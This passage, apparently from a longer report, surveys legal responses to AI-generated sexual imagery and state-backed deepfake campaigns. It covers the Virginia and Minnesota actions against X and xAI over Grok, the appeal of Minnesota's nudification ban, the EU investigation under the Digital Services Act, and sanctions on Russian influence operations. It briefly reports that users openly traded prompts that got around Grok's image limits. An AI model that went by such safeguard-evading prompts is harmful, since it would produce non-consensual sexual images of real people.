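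Virginia makes a similar argument, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The state says X misled people in January when it announced limits on editing pictures of real people, because users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. It also says that restricting image requests to paying users "simply made that generation profitable", and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded prompts that got around Grok's limits.

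SpaceXSI replies that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", and it has sued at least three users.

U.S. federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, but courts have not settled whether this covers pictures made by a platform's own AI. A state can avoid much of that dispute by suing a company over its own misleading statements. It would then have to prove what the company told consumers and why that was misleading. X's January announcement concerned Grok's account on X, so the companies may argue that it was true. The states can reply that an ordinary reader would have thought it covered Grok as a whole.

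Consumer protection law is not well suited to protecting the people in the pictures, though, because it protects customers and many of the women may never have used Grok. Virginia is asking for $2,500 per wilful violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations, with a thousand costing $2.5 million and a million costing $2.5 billion.

#### Minnesota

Minnesota chose to regulate the tools directly. State senator Erin Maye Quade drafted its law after learning that one man had used social media photographs of about 80 women he knew to make sexual images of them, according to Rochefort's *xAI attaque en justice l'État qui veut empêcher Grok de dénuder* (2026). The law forbids website operators and software developers to let users make a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. It sets penalties for companies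 of up to $500,000 per violation and allows victims to sue. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that only one legislator voted against it.

The company, then suing as xAI, challenged the law in late July, days before it took effect. It argues that the law is an "overbroad, content-based ban" on speech. American courts usually uphold laws that restrict speech because of its content only if those laws serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. Minnesota replies that its law is narrowly tailored, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026).

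On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, but he did not assess whether its free-speech argument was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Neither ruling therefore shows how the courts will decide the constitutional question.

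The company's argument is strongest for images that harm nobody. The ban described in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) depends on what the picture shows, whereas the EU's also depends on whether the person consented. If Minnesota's law has no exception for consent, it could stop an adult from making a nude picture of herself. But such an exception would also help people who lie about having consent.

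Minnesota's argument is strongest for images of children and of adults who did not consent. The company says that Grok has "rigorous protections" against nudified images. If those protections work well, the law should cost it little, yet it told the court that it would suspend features in Minnesota for fear of fines. Even a good filter sometimes fails, and ten failures could cost $5 million at $500,000 per violation.

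#### The European Commission

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before launching Grok's features.

None of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". After studying how the two services fit together, Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, though X could argue that Grok is a separate product that its reports didn't need to cover. Vergnolle's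 conclusion seems right at least for the Grok account that posted edited pictures directly in X's threads. It is less obvious for pictures that people made on Grok's own website and never posted.

Vergnolle also asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of the ones it has. The nudification ban adds coverage of small apps and standalone websites, which the DSA's rules for very large platforms don't reach. But it will do little if regulators take years to apply it. The investigation that led to X's €120 million fine lasted about two years, and at that pace the Grok case would end in early 2028.

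### Why a foreign state is harder to reach

Most of these laws work best against a person or company that a court can find and punish. A local maker usually has a home, a bank account and a computer that police can search. Rotondo ignored an Australian regulator while he was abroad, but he had to answer to an Australian court once he was in the country.

A state operator rarely has to appear in a foreign court. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, and governments generally have immunity from one another's courts. Even if prosecutors identify the person who made a fake, the government that employs that person may also control the police who would have to make the arrest.

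Governments therefore turn to sanctions, which freeze the assets of those named and forbid others to do business with them. In December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation, saying it had used generative AI to spread false stories with funding from Russian military intelligence. A year later, the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, the former Florida sheriff's deputy whom investigators connect to the CopyCop network. Sanctions can make it harder to travel abroad and pay for servers. CopyCop continued to set up websites in 2025 despite the American sanctions, though it might have set up more without them.

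Exposing a campaign takes fewer resources and is often faster. A government or company can publish the campaign's accounts and methods so that platforms can remove the accounts and journalists know what to look for. The United States has become less able to do this since 2025, when it closed an FBI task force and a State Department office that worked on foreign influence. Companies such as OpenAI still publish their findings, but they mainly see what happens on their own services.

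Governments can also protest through diplomatic channels. In December 2025, Germany summoned the Russian ambassador over a campaign that had used deepfakes and fake news sites before that year's federal election. Such a protest punishes nobody, but it puts an accusation on record and can prepare allies for joint sanctions.

The duties on companies can still affect a campaign whose operators are out of reach. Under the DSA, an EU regulator can fine a platform that repeatedly fails to deal with a campaign's fake accounts and paid advertisements, even when it can't fine the campaign's operator, such as Russian military intelligence.
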